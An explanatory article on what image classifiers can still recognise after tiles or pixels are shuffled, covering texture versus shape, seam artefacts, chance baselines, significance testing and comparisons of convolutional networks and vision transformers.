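# What image classifiers can still recognise when spatial structure is destroyed

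## What survives when the parts of an image are moved

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "magpie" or "teapot". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs. One way researchers study these networks is to cut each photograph into square tiles, rearrange the tiles, and count how often the network still returns the right label.

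Image classifiers can often still recognise a picture after its parts are moved. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) moved, turned or replaced the tiles of photographs until they judged most of the pictures hard for a person to recognise. A vision transformer, a type of network explained below, still labelled examples as a keeshond (a breed of dog) or a magpie with high confidence. Its accuracy stayed far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. People find shuffled pictures harder to recognise when the tiles are smaller. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) showed shuffled pictures to 20 participants for a fifth of a second each. The participants kept 96.5% of their normal accuracy when the picture was in nine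 tiles and 76.3% when it was in 36.

So some evidence about the object survives the shuffle. Identifying that evidence requires knowing something about how the networks process an image and how each kind of shuffle changes the image.

### How the networks process an image

Many of these experiments use colour images of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the computer receives the image as a table of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A classifier converts the table into one score per class, and the highest score determines the label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the scores agree with the known labels of example images. These examples usually come from ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

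A convolutional network applies small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, with the same weights at every position in the image. Each later layer filters the output of the layer before it. The receptive field of a unit (one number in a layer's output) is the region of the input image that can affect it. With 3 × 3 filters, this region is 3 × 3 pixels in the first layer and widens by two pixels with each further layer, reaching 41 × 41 after 20 layers. Networks also subsample, keeping only about every second position, which makes the receptive field grow much faster.

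A unit's output depends mostly on an area smaller than its nominal receptive field. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, pointed out that a pixel at the centre of the field is connected to the unit by many more paths than a pixel at the edge. They proved that in idealised networks, influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. For *n* layers of *k* × *k* filters with equal weights, the standard deviation of that curve is √(*n*(*k*² − 1)/12). In the 20-layer example, this is about 3.7 pixels, while the field is 41 pixels wide. Training and subsampling both enlarge the effective field, but a network whose receptive field covers the whole picture may still rely mostly on regions smaller than a tile.

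*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which adapts a design from language processing and treats pieces of an image like words in a sentence. The network cuts an image of height *H* and width *W* into *N* = *HW*/*P*² square patches of side *P*. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 × 224 image becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. The network converts the pixel values in each patch into a vector and adds a position embedding, a second, learned vector specific to the patch's place in the grid. Later layers then use self-attention to update each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of all the others, near or far.

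The position embeddings are the transformer's only record of where each patch was in the image. Without them, any order of the 196 patches would give the same output. At the start of training they contain no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn every spatial relation from examples. A convolutional network has the relation between neighbouring pixels built into each layer.

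### Texture, shape, colour and shortcuts

Colour here means the pixel values, regardless of position. Texture is a fine, repeating surface pattern, such as fur or brickwork, whose statistics do not depend on its position in the image. Local shape covers contours and object parts small enough to fit inside one tile, such as an eye or a door handle. Global shape is the object's outline and the arrangement of its parts across the picture.

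In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) isolated global shape by generating sets of 16 square tiles that form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so only the arrangement distinguishes the two animals.

Features are harder to separate in ordinary photographs, and in practice a feature is defined as whatever a given procedure removes. The line between local and global shape therefore depends on the tile size. A car wheel 60 pixels across can fit inside a 75-pixel tile but not a 37-pixel one. Burgert and colleagues describe shuffling nine tiles as suppressing global shape and shuffling 36 as suppressing local shape, although small contours survive the 36-tile shuffle too.

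The definition of texture is also disputed. Burgert and colleagues count repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail as texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, require a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, and they class non-repeating geometric structure as shape, however small. Burgert's group would therefore class a single scratch on a table top as texture, while Kim's would class it as shape. Kim and colleagues also object that the earlier tests do not fully account for low-level texture cues. Burgert and colleagues concede that the features are continuous and interdependent, and that no transformation isolates one of them perfectly.

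A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in a particular dataset, is not what the task is meant to test, and fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of networks that recognise cows on grass but fail on cows at the beach. Another network appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but it had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

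They also built a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location or the number of white pixels would each have been enough to classify these images correctly. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. An ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training images, could not have revealed this.

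Geirhos and colleagues write that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". Texture is therefore not necessarily a shortcut, since stripes, for example, are a good way to recognise a zebra in most photographs.

### What each rearrangement keeps, loses and adds

| Rearrangement | Kept exactly | Lost | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffle | All pixel values and their counts | Texture, local and global shape, layout of the scene | Pixel-sized noise |
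| Patch shuffle | Everything inside each tile | Positions of the tiles, contours longer than a tile | False edges at the seams |
| Patch rotation | Position of each tile, and its content apart from the turn | Upright orientation, contours that cross a seam | False edges, parts at unusual angles |
| Pixel shuffle within tiles | Position and colour counts of each tile | Texture and local shape | Noise inside each tile, visible blocks |

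A complete pixel shuffle moves all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image to new positions. Only statistics that ignore position survive, such as the average colour. The version in *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently* (2022) moves pixels with an adjustable probability, and when that probability is low, an outline can still show through the noise.

Patch shuffle cuts the image into equal square tiles and rearranges them. On a 224 × 224 image, a 3 × 3 grid gives nine tiles about 75 pixels wide, and a 6 × 6 grid gives 36 tiles about 37 pixels wide. Using tiles 16 pixels wide gives 196 tiles. Neither 3 nor 6 divides 224 evenly, so the experimenter has to round, crop or resize.

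An observer could in principle recover the global shape of an image after its tiles are shuffled. The borders of tiles that were neighbours still match, as in a jigsaw puzzle, and nine tiles have only 362,880 possible orders. Reassembling the image is much harder with smaller tiles.

The seams between tiles are a more practical problem. Where a tile of sky lands next to a tile of fur, the picture gains a sharp straight edge that no object produced. Small tiles make this worse because more of their pixels lie on the border, about 23% in a 16-pixel tile (60 of 256) against roughly 5% in a 75-pixel tile. To measure the effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams of a shuffled image, two pixels wide, onto the intact original. With an 8 × 8 grid, a standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 0.54 with the seams alone and 0.07 with the real shuffle. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional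 design, scored 0.91 and 0.35. The seams explain a good part of the ResNet-50's loss, but not the whole loss for either model. The pasted seams also interrupt some real contours, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of the added edges.

The same group checked numerically that patch shuffle removes shape and preserves texture. On 800 ImageNet images with a 6 × 6 grid, their texture score stayed at 1.000 and their shape score fell to 0.176. However, the texture score cannot exceed 1, so it does not reflect any fine detail that the seams between patches add. The shape score compares edges position by position, so an intact eye in a new place counts as lost shape.

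The effect of shuffling tiles on a vision transformer depends on whether the tiles line up with the network's patches. Qin and colleagues chose tile sizes that are multiples of the patch size, so every patch stays whole, and they note that shuffling the tiles then amounts to shuffling the position embeddings. With an even 6 × 6 grid and 16-pixel patches, four of the five seams in each direction cut through patches, and 96 of the 196 patches contain a seam. A convolutional network's filters cross the seams in either case.

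Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, suggest that grid shuffling may be less meaningful for vision transformers, because earlier work found them resilient to it. They replace the square grid with irregular cells, usually 32, and fill each with a random piece of the same image, which avoids a regular grid of seams. However, some parts of the picture may appear twice and others not at all, so even the colour counts no longer match the original.

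Patch rotation turns each tile in place by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, chosen at random, so a quarter of the tiles stay upright on average. The rough layout also survives, with sky still at the top and the animal in the middle. A network that does well on rotated tiles may therefore be using the global arrangement, which patch shuffle would have removed. Poor performance may only mean that the network's training included few rotated features, such as upside-down eyes.

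Shuffling the pixels within each tile while leaving the tiles in place is roughly the reverse of patch shuffle. *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently* describes it as altering only local structure, and patch shuffle as altering only global structure. But patch shuffle also alters some local structure, because it breaks small contours that cross the tile edges.

All of these procedures can apply either the same rearrangement to every image (a fixed order) or a different one to each image (a random order). A fixed order destroys no information, since anyone who knows the order can reverse it. However, it separates neighbouring pixels, and a convolutional network depends on their being close together.

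*Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) trained and tested networks on two versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits: the normal images, and images with their pixels rearranged by the same shuffle. A convolutional network reached 99.5% on the normal digits and did consistently worse on the shuffled ones. A fully connected network, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, learned both versions almost equally well. On ImageNet, *MLP-Mixer* (2021) reports that applying the same shuffle to every image lowered performance by about 75% for a ResNet and about 45% for the Mixer, a network without convolutions over neighbouring pixels. The size of the drop reflects how poorly a network's built-in assumptions about pixel layout fit the shuffled images.

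When each image is shuffled in a different random order, position carries no usable information, so a network can learn only from the unordered collection of pixels or tiles. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained networks to identify which of three large photo collections an image came from. With shuffled pixels, accuracy was 58.5% for a fixed order and 52.2% for random orders, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With larger tiles, fixed and random orders gave almost identical results. The choice of fixed or random orders matters less for a network already trained on intact pictures, because it was trained on neither, but using a single fixed order still makes the result depend on which order was drawn.

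### Testing a trained network and training a new one

Readers often confuse two experimental designs that use shuffled images. In the first, researchers train a network on intact photographs, then test it on shuffled ones without changing its weights. This tests what that particular network uses. If accuracy stays high, the cues that survive shuffling are enough for it to recognise the images. The network may still use global shape in a normal photograph, where several cues agree and any of them might be enough.

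A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the network may have needed the lost arrangement or been disturbed by the unfamiliar seams. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, compares an ordinary network with one trained to favour edges. The edge-trained network's accuracy dropped faster as the grid became finer, and the paper presents this as support for a shift towards shape. That interpretation is reasonable, but greater sensitivity to the false edges at the seams would produce a similar curve.

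The other design trains a new network on shuffled images from the start, to test what information the data contain. If the network succeeds, the shuffled images must hold enough information to predict the label. Failure is weaker evidence, since a different network or a longer training run might have succeeded. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, networks trained on shuffled 16-pixel tiles came close to the 82% that the same design reached on intact images, so the content of small tiles is nearly sufficient to identify the collection. This result does not show whether a network trained on intact images relies on that content.

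Qin and colleagues used both designs, and the two results are easy to confuse. They first tested existing transformers on altered images. They then trained a new transformer only on shuffled images and tested it on intact ones. It reached 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, about five percentage points below a normally trained network, so cues learned from disordered tiles are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-R, a test set of cartoons and other artistic renditions of the same classes, the gap widened to 17 points. Some of those cues evidently work well on photographs but poorly elsewhere, as shortcuts do.

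### Five sources of the remaining accuracy

A network might still return "zebra" for a photograph of a zebra on dry grassland that has been cut into 36 tiles and shuffled. When a network classifies shuffled images correctly, the evidence can come from colour, texture, intact object parts, the background, or artefacts of how the pictures were collected.

The classifier may have recognised the shuffled zebra by colour, since black and white next to straw yellow is an uncommon combination. It may have used texture, since a 37-pixel tile from the animal's flank can contain several stripes. Burgert and colleagues found that zebra was among the ImageNet classes least affected by this shuffle, together with guacamole, stone wall and spider's web. Those classes also have distinctive textures, which suggests that the classifier used texture, though the accuracy figure alone is not enough to confirm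 this.

An ear or a hoof may also have stayed whole inside one tile. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) looked at which small regions gave the strongest evidence for each class in networks that ignore layout, and found that for flamingos it was the beak.

The grass is a fourth possibility, as it was with the cows. Surroundings can also be more specific than grass. Brendel and Bethge found that the evidence for the tench, a large fish, often came from human fingers in front of a greenish background, because people like to be photographed holding their catch.

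Finally, the zebra pictures may share traces of their source. If most of them came from one safari website, a classifier could predict the label from a watermark or a typical image resolution, without using the animal. Zeng and colleagues mention differences in compression and resolution as possible cues.

Five networks, each using only one of these sources, could all label the picture correctly. They could also reach the same accuracy on a thousand similar pictures, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them.

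Colour and texture are less useful for recognising a car, because cars come in many colours and have smooth surfaces, while a headlamp or a number plate is strong evidence. Even so, cutting the image into finer tiles would not show whether a classifier relies on parts such as the wheels. The cuts would also break up road markings and any dealer's watermark, so a fall in the score could come from the loss of any of these.

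A second alteration can remove some of the cues that survive a shuffle. Converting the shuffled zebra image to grey removes its hues, and painting over the animal before the shuffle leaves only the background and traces of how the image was collected. Pixel shuffle removes the most in one step because it preserves only the number of pixels of each colour. Those counts still combine the zebra with the grass and include any tint that the camera or website applied.

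## When accuracy on scrambled images is above chance

Researchers have to establish that a network did better than chance on scrambled images before asking which cue it used. Chance accuracy is the share of correct answers expected from guessing without seeing the images. With *K* equally frequent classes, it is 1/*K*, or 25% for four classes.

### Baselines for unequal classes

Yauney and Mimno (2024) point out in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* that uniform guessing gives 1/*K* even when some classes are more common than others. Whatever the true label is, the guess matches it one time in *K*. But a network can beat this figure without using the images. If 80% of its training X-rays show healthy lungs, it can learn to answer "healthy" every time and score about 80% on similar test images, compared with 50% for uniform guessing between two classes. The accuracy of always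 giving the most common label is called the majority-class baseline.

The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Inferring Dietary Behavior Change Receptivity from Egocentric Images* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts people's answers on a five-point scale from photographs of the places where they eat. On one question it got 23.3% right, which is better than random guessing (19.1%) but worse than always choosing the most common answer (27.2%).

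Another solution is to compute the accuracy within each class and average the results. A classifier that always gives the same answer then scores 100% on one class and zero on the others, so the baseline returns to 1/*K*. Burgert and colleagues report that a network trained on DermaMNIST, a collection of skin-lesion images, reached 79.1% by plain accuracy and 54.4% by the class average. Because the collection is so unbalanced, 1/*K* is too low a baseline for the plain accuracy.

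### How many correct answers are enough

A classifier that is only guessing can also score above chance by luck. If a test has *n* independent images and chance accuracy is *c*, the probability of getting at least *z* right by guessing is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) *c*ⁱ(1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ over all *i* from *z* to *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from *n*. Researchers usually call a score significant when this probability is below 5%.

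With 15 equally frequent classes and 90 test images, guessing yields 6 correct answers on average, or 6.7%. The probability of guessing 10 or more correctly is 7.7%, and of 11 or more, 3.7%. A network must therefore get at least 11 right (12.2%), almost twice the chance level, to be significantly above chance at the 5% level. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (Erukude, 2024) used a test set of this size, and one of its scores on shuffled tiles was 9%, which guessing would match or beat about a quarter of the time.

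In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) describe the same problem in classifying brain signals. They trained classifiers on random noise and found that accuracy in two-class tasks could reach 70% or more when samples were small. Their article includes a table of thresholds, which are best read as scores to exceed. For 100 trials and two classes, the table lists 58%, but a guesser gets 58 or more right 6.7% of the time. The probability of getting 59 or more right is below 5%.

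The threshold moves closer to chance as the number of images grows. It lies roughly 1.645 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*) above *c*, so a hundred times as many images bring it ten times closer. For 15 classes and 10,000 images, the threshold is 709 correct answers, or 7.1%, compared with 6.7% by chance. A network could reach 7.1% by recognising about one image in 220 and guessing the rest, so a significant result can reflect very little recognition.

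### Many tests and repeated pictures

Experiments with shuffled images usually produce many scores, one for each tile size, dataset and network. In the example with 90 images, each test has a 3.7% chance of a false alarm, so ten independent tests have a 31% chance of at least one.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With ten tests the limit becomes 0.5%, and the network needs 14 correct answers out of 90 instead of 11. *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity* applied this correction to 14 comparisons of brain recordings, which raised the requirement from 167 to 175 correct trials out of 300.

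If researchers report only their best score, the fair comparison is with the best of several random guessers. Yauney and Mimno give a formula for this baseline. On a two-class test with 100 examples, the best of ten guessers scores 57.5% on average. They applied the formula to language models, choosing the best of up to 200 prompts in each of 288 experiments. The best score beat ordinary chance in 255 experiments, but in 56 of those it did not beat the best guesser. In the 15-class example, the best of ten guessers gets almost 10 images right on average, rather than 6. The same reasoning applies when researchers try ten tile sizes and report only the most striking result.

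The binomial test also assumes that the images are independent. Near-duplicates break this assumption because a network tends to get two almost identical pictures both right or both wrong. Erukude started from 165 photographs of faces, added mirrored and upside-down copies to make 495 images, and took the 90 test images from these. Suppose the 90 were 30 photographs in three versions each, and the network always gave all three versions the same answer. The test would then contain only 30 independent answers, and the threshold would rise from 12.2% to 16.7%.

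Answers within a group usually agree only partly. If *n* images are divided into groups of *m*, and results within a group have correlation *ρ*, the effective sample size is *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of language models on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results within each set have a correlation near 0.9. Its roughly 5,000 questions therefore provide about as much information as 130 independent ones, which increases the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

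The effective sample size depends on the analysis as well as the dataset. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations at the median and 621 at the 95th percentile. For shuffled images, this means measuring the correlation on the shuffled images themselves, because a classifier may no longer give near-copies the same answer once they are shuffled in different orders.

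Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to calculate a standard error from the individual scores and their groups. On one reading test, this standard error was three times the ordinary one. The method needs a lot of data. In simulations with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

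Repeated images can affect accuracy on a single class much more than accuracy on the whole dataset. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that 34 of the 50 validation images for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires, so accuracy on that class measures performance on 17 buildings at most. Among all 50,000 validation images, the paper reports only 69 in groups of near-duplicates, too few to affect the overall score much.

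Copies shared between the training and test sets can raise the score itself, because the network may have memorised the training copy. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found near-duplicates in the training set for 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100, two widely used collections of small photographs.

### Comparing networks that start from different accuracies

A network that scores 95% on intact images can lose more accuracy from shuffling than one that scores 50%. Researchers therefore often report relative accuracy, which is the accuracy on altered images, *a*, divided by the accuracy on the originals, *a*₀. This ratio does not correct for guessing. With four classes, a network that scores 50% on intact images and only guesses on shuffled ones still has a relative accuracy of 50%, because guessing is right about 25% of the time.

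Chance-corrected accuracy removes the credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a network recognises a share *s* of the shuffled images and guesses uniformly on the rest. If chance accuracy is *c*, the network's accuracy is *a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*, so *s* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). Dividing this by the share for intact images, where accuracy is *a*₀, gives (*a* − *c*)/(*a*₀ − *c*). This ratio is 0 when accuracy on shuffled images is at chance and 1 when shuffling leaves accuracy unchanged.

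The two measures can rank networks differently, as in this invented example with four equally frequent classes:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact images | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy on shuffled images | 55% | 30% |
| Relative accuracy | 57.9% | 60.0% |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | 42.9% | 20.0% |

Network B looks slightly more robust by relative accuracy, although its 30% accuracy is only five points above chance. With 1,000 classes, the two measures are almost the same. The corrected score becomes unstable when *a*₀ is close to chance, because a small error in either accuracy is divided by a very small number.

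The names of these measures vary, so readers have to check which formula a study used. Burgert and colleagues call both "relative accuracy". They use the plain ratio to compare people with networks and the corrected version to compare datasets.

In their comparison with people, chance accuracy can be below 1/16 even though there were 16 classes, because a network's answer counted as correct only if its confidence in the right class exceeded 0.5. A network that spreads its confidence evenly over the classes never reaches 0.5, so it scores zero. If a network ignores the image but has more than 0.5 confidence in some class on a share *q* of the pictures, its chance accuracy is *q*/16. Human participants had a "not clear" button, which lowers their chance level in the same way. Subtracting the full 1/16 to correct for chance would therefore subtract too much.

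The threshold also affects the scores directly. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the class with the highest confidence instead of applying the threshold, the relative accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 on 36 shuffled tiles rose from 27.6% to 36.1%. The ranking of the three networks they compared this way did not change.

Other researchers account for differences in accuracy on intact images by scoring only the images that each network classified correctly when intact. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports this score for networks whose accuracy on intact images of everyday objects from Caltech-256 ranged from 66% to 83%. Unlike relative accuracy, this score ignores images that the network got wrong when intact but right after shuffling. If a network with 50% accuracy on intact images from ten classes guesses at random on the shuffled ones, its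 relative accuracy is 20%, but its accuracy on the previously correct images is only 10%.

If each network is tested only on images it previously classified correctly, the networks face different tests. *Defective Convolutional Networks* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2019) avoided this by using only images that both of its networks had classified correctly. *RANDOM MASK* (2020) was stricter and used 5,000 images that both networks had classified correctly with over 99% confidence. Selecting images this way makes the comparison fairer but favours easy pictures, so the scores probably overstate how well the networks would do on a full test set. It can also leave some classes with more images than others, which changes the majority-class baseline.

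### When the score is exactly at chance

A network can score at chance even when the images contain usable information, either because training failed or because it gives every image the same label. With 15 classes and six test images of each, a network that always gives the same label gets exactly 6 of 90 right. Random guessing gets exactly 6 right only about 17% of the time.

Erukude's results include a suspicious case of this kind. A network trained on the whole face photographs scored 6.6%, almost exactly chance, after a smoothing filter and a Fourier transform, which describes an image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels. The same design scored 60% without the smoothing, and still scored 13% on small background corners put through both steps. A failed training run explains this pattern more easily than a complete loss of information. A list of the network's answers would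 show whether it always gave the same label, and its accuracy on the training images would show whether it had learned anything.

A network can also be poorly suited to using information that is present in an image. This is true of convolutional networks when every image is shuffled in the same order. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, a convolutional network lost considerable accuracy on 32-pixel photographs shuffled this way, even when they were cut into only four tiles per side.

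Scores below chance need similar care, especially under cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a different part of the data for testing. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues found that with small samples and weak effects, cross-validated accuracy can fall well below chance, even though its most common value is above chance. For example, if two classes are equally frequent and the researcher holds out one image at a time, the held-out image's class is always in the minority among the remaining images, so a classifier that predicts the majority label gets every image wrong.

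### Control runs

A permutation test measures the chance level instead of taking it from theory. The researcher assigns the labels to the images at random, trains and tests the classifier again, and repeats this many times. Combrisson and Jerbi count the real score as significant at the 1% level if it beats the scores from all of 99 such runs. *MVPA 7*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, recommends permutation tests for cross-validated scores and the binomial test otherwise. Permutation tests take more computing time. *Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task* used binomial thresholds for most of its brain-signal tasks and reran the full procedure with shuffled labels only where there were few combinations to test.

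Near-duplicate images should share a label when the labels are permuted. If copies of one photograph are in both the training and test sets, the network can then score above 1/*K* on meaningless labels, which exposes the leak. Giving each copy its own random label would hide the leak.

Permuted labels cannot show which cue the network used. The accuracy of a classifier trained only on colour histograms, which count the pixels in each range of colours, shows how well colour alone can predict the labels. If a network does no better than this on shuffled tiles, its score is no evidence that it used texture or object parts. Burgert and colleagues found that networks lost almost all their accuracy when only colour remained, but those networks had learned from intact photographs and had little reason to rely on colour. A classifier trained on histograms is therefore a fairer test of what colour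 can predict.

Repeating the test with several random shuffles shows how much the score depends on a particular arrangement. *Semantic-Syntactic Discrepancy in Images (SSDI)* (2024) reports the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds. But five shuffles of 90 images are not 450 independent images. Miller's advice on repeated answers to the same question also applies here, which is to average the results for each image first and then calculate the error across images.

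To test for artefacts of how the images were collected, a researcher can train the network on images from some websites, cameras or hospitals and test it on images from others. In *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, a classifier trained on brain recordings did not exceed chance on samples from outside the original study. If accuracy on shuffled images also falls to chance on new sources, the network may have relied on traces of the original sources. The new images may also be harder to classify, so the researcher should compare this drop with the drop on intact images under the same split.

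## Convolutional networks trained on intact photographs and tested on shuffled ones

Two papers from 2019 used patch shuffle to test whether a change in training or design had made a convolutional network rely more on shape. In both, the researchers expected a network that relied more on shape to lose more accuracy than an ordinary one when the tiles were shuffled. Later experiments showed that other factors also affect how much accuracy a convolutional network loses.

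### The 2019 comparisons

*Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* examined networks trained to resist small pixel changes designed to cause errors. Ordinary training reduces the average of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*), where the loss ℓ measures how badly the network's output *f*(*x*) for an image *x* fits the label *y*. Adversarial training reduces the average of max ℓ(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), where *δ* ranges over all pixel changes up to a set size. An algorithm searches for the change that maximises the loss, usually in 20 small steps. Such changes can disrupt fine texture but leave an object's outline almost intact.

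For each dataset, the paper compared 11 versions of ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network. Nine had adversarial training of different kinds and strengths, and one had ordinary training. Because adversarial training lowers accuracy on intact images, the researchers added an eleventh, "underfitted" network with ordinary training but similarly low accuracy. The table gives percentage scores for four of these networks on Caltech-256. The scores on shuffled tiles cover only the images that each network had classified correctly when intact.

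| Network | Intact images | 4 tiles | 16 tiles | 64 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.3 | 84.8 | 51.5 | 10.8 |
| Underfitted | 69.0 | 75.6 | 33.4 | 6.0 |
| Adversarial, similar accuracy to the underfitted network | 69.8 | 63.4 | 22.2 | 8.5 |
| Adversarial, highest accuracy on intact images | 79.1 | 78.1 | 35.0 | 8.4 |

On images cut into 16 shuffled tiles, the network with ordinary training scored 29 points higher than the adversarially trained network in the third row. The underfitted network almost matched that adversarially trained network on intact images but scored 11 points higher on the shuffled ones. Lower accuracy on intact images could therefore explain about 18 of the 29 points, and the other 11 fit the paper's conclusion that adversarial training shifts a network towards shape.

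The paper also tested the networks on images with every pixel value pushed towards 0 or 1, which removes most texture but keeps the contours. At the strongest setting, the adversarially trained network in the third row kept 49.3% of its correct answers, compared with 20.0% for the ordinarily trained network and 23.1% for the underfitted one. This is better evidence that the adversarially trained network uses shape than its poorer results on shuffled images, because it did better than the others when the contours remained.

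On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the network with ordinary training scored 66.7% on 4 tiles, 24.9% on 16 and 4.5% on 64. It beat the other ten networks on 4 and 16 tiles, but nine of them beat it on 64. The original images are 64 pixels wide, so each of the 64 tiles contains 8 × 8 original pixels, enlarged to fit the network. Such a tile holds so little information that the ranking on 64 tiles is probably not evidence about shape. The number of tiles is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when datasets differ in resolution.

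Luo and colleagues changed the network's design instead. Before training, they randomly chose units in the early layers of a ResNet-18 and permanently set their output to zero. They found that keeping only a small share of the units active, such as 10%, worked best. With most neighbouring units switched off, the active ones capture little detail about texture, so the network should have to learn other cues.

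They tested this "defective" network on ImageNet images that both it and an ordinary ResNet-18 had classified correctly. Its accuracy was 96.3% when the images were cut into 4 shuffled tiles, 56.9% with 16 tiles and 9.0% with 64. The ordinary network did better at all three grid sizes. They took this as evidence that the defective network relies less on texture and more on shape.

Some of the extra loss could also come from the fixed positions of the silent units, even if the defective network made no more use of shape than an ordinary one. An ordinary convolutional network processes a tile in much the same way wherever the tile lands. In the defective network, a different pattern of working units processes the tile after it moves.

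### Differences between architectures

Networks can react very differently to shuffled tiles even when nobody has tried to change their use of shape. Heinert and colleagues tested 43 pretrained networks on 1,200 ImageNet images from 16 everyday categories. They shuffled 64 square tiles, each 28 pixels wide, and also tried diamond-shaped tiles of similar size and the 32 irregular cells that they eventually adopted. These are the accuracies of seven convolutional networks, in percent:

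| Network | Intact | Square tiles | Diamond tiles | Irregular cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY | 99.6 | 96.3 | 68.6 | 98.6 |
| ConvNeXt L | 99.6 | 92.4 | 50.4 | 96.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.0 | 76.3 | 6.6 | 84.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 98.9 | 66.4 | 3.6 | 84.8 |
| DPN92 | 99.2 | 32.3 | 8.3 | 75.4 |
| VGG19 | 98.3 | 21.8 | 14.7 | 77.4 |
| Inception v3 | 99.0 | 18.6 | 7.0 | 66.8 |

All seven networks recognise at least 98% of the intact images, but their accuracy on square tiles ranges from 18.6% to 96.3%. Heinert and colleagues concluded that the test is almost trivial for some architectures and very hard for others, and rejected it as a measure of texture use.

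These networks differ in training data as well as architecture. RegNetY and ConvNeXt L were pretrained on image collections far larger than ImageNet, but so was ResNeXt101, which scored only 58.8% on square tiles. Depth made no consistent difference, since five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers all scored between 66% and 76%.

The training recipe also affects how much accuracy a network keeps. In the experiment by Burgert and colleagues that included human participants, a ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy after basic training when images were cut into 36 tiles and shuffled, and 62% after a modern recipe with more varied augmentation. Augmentation alters the training images at random, for example by cropping them or pasting a piece of one image into another.

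Results for a given architecture are also hard to compare across studies. In the seam experiment by Burgert and colleagues, the ResNet-50 with the modern recipe scored 0.34 on 64 tiles, while the ResNet-50 in the table scored 0.76. Both experiments used 16 everyday categories, but the images and trained weights differed, and Burgert and colleagues usually applied their confidence threshold.

The seams between tiles can greatly affect recognition. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.3% on square tiles to 6.6% on diamond tiles, close to the 6.25% expected from uniform guessing among 16 categories. A lack of local content can hardly explain the drop, because the diamonds hold about as much of the picture as the squares. The diamonds' borders run diagonally, however, and photographs may contain more horizontal and vertical edges than diagonal ones, which would make square seams more familiar to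 the network.

Scores were much higher on the irregular cells than on the square tiles, especially for VGG19 and Inception v3. These two networks can evidently recognise many objects when their global arrangement is destroyed, which their scores on square tiles would not suggest. But the irregular cells are about twice as large on average, so the comparison does not show whether the regular grid or the smaller tile size lowered the scores on square tiles.

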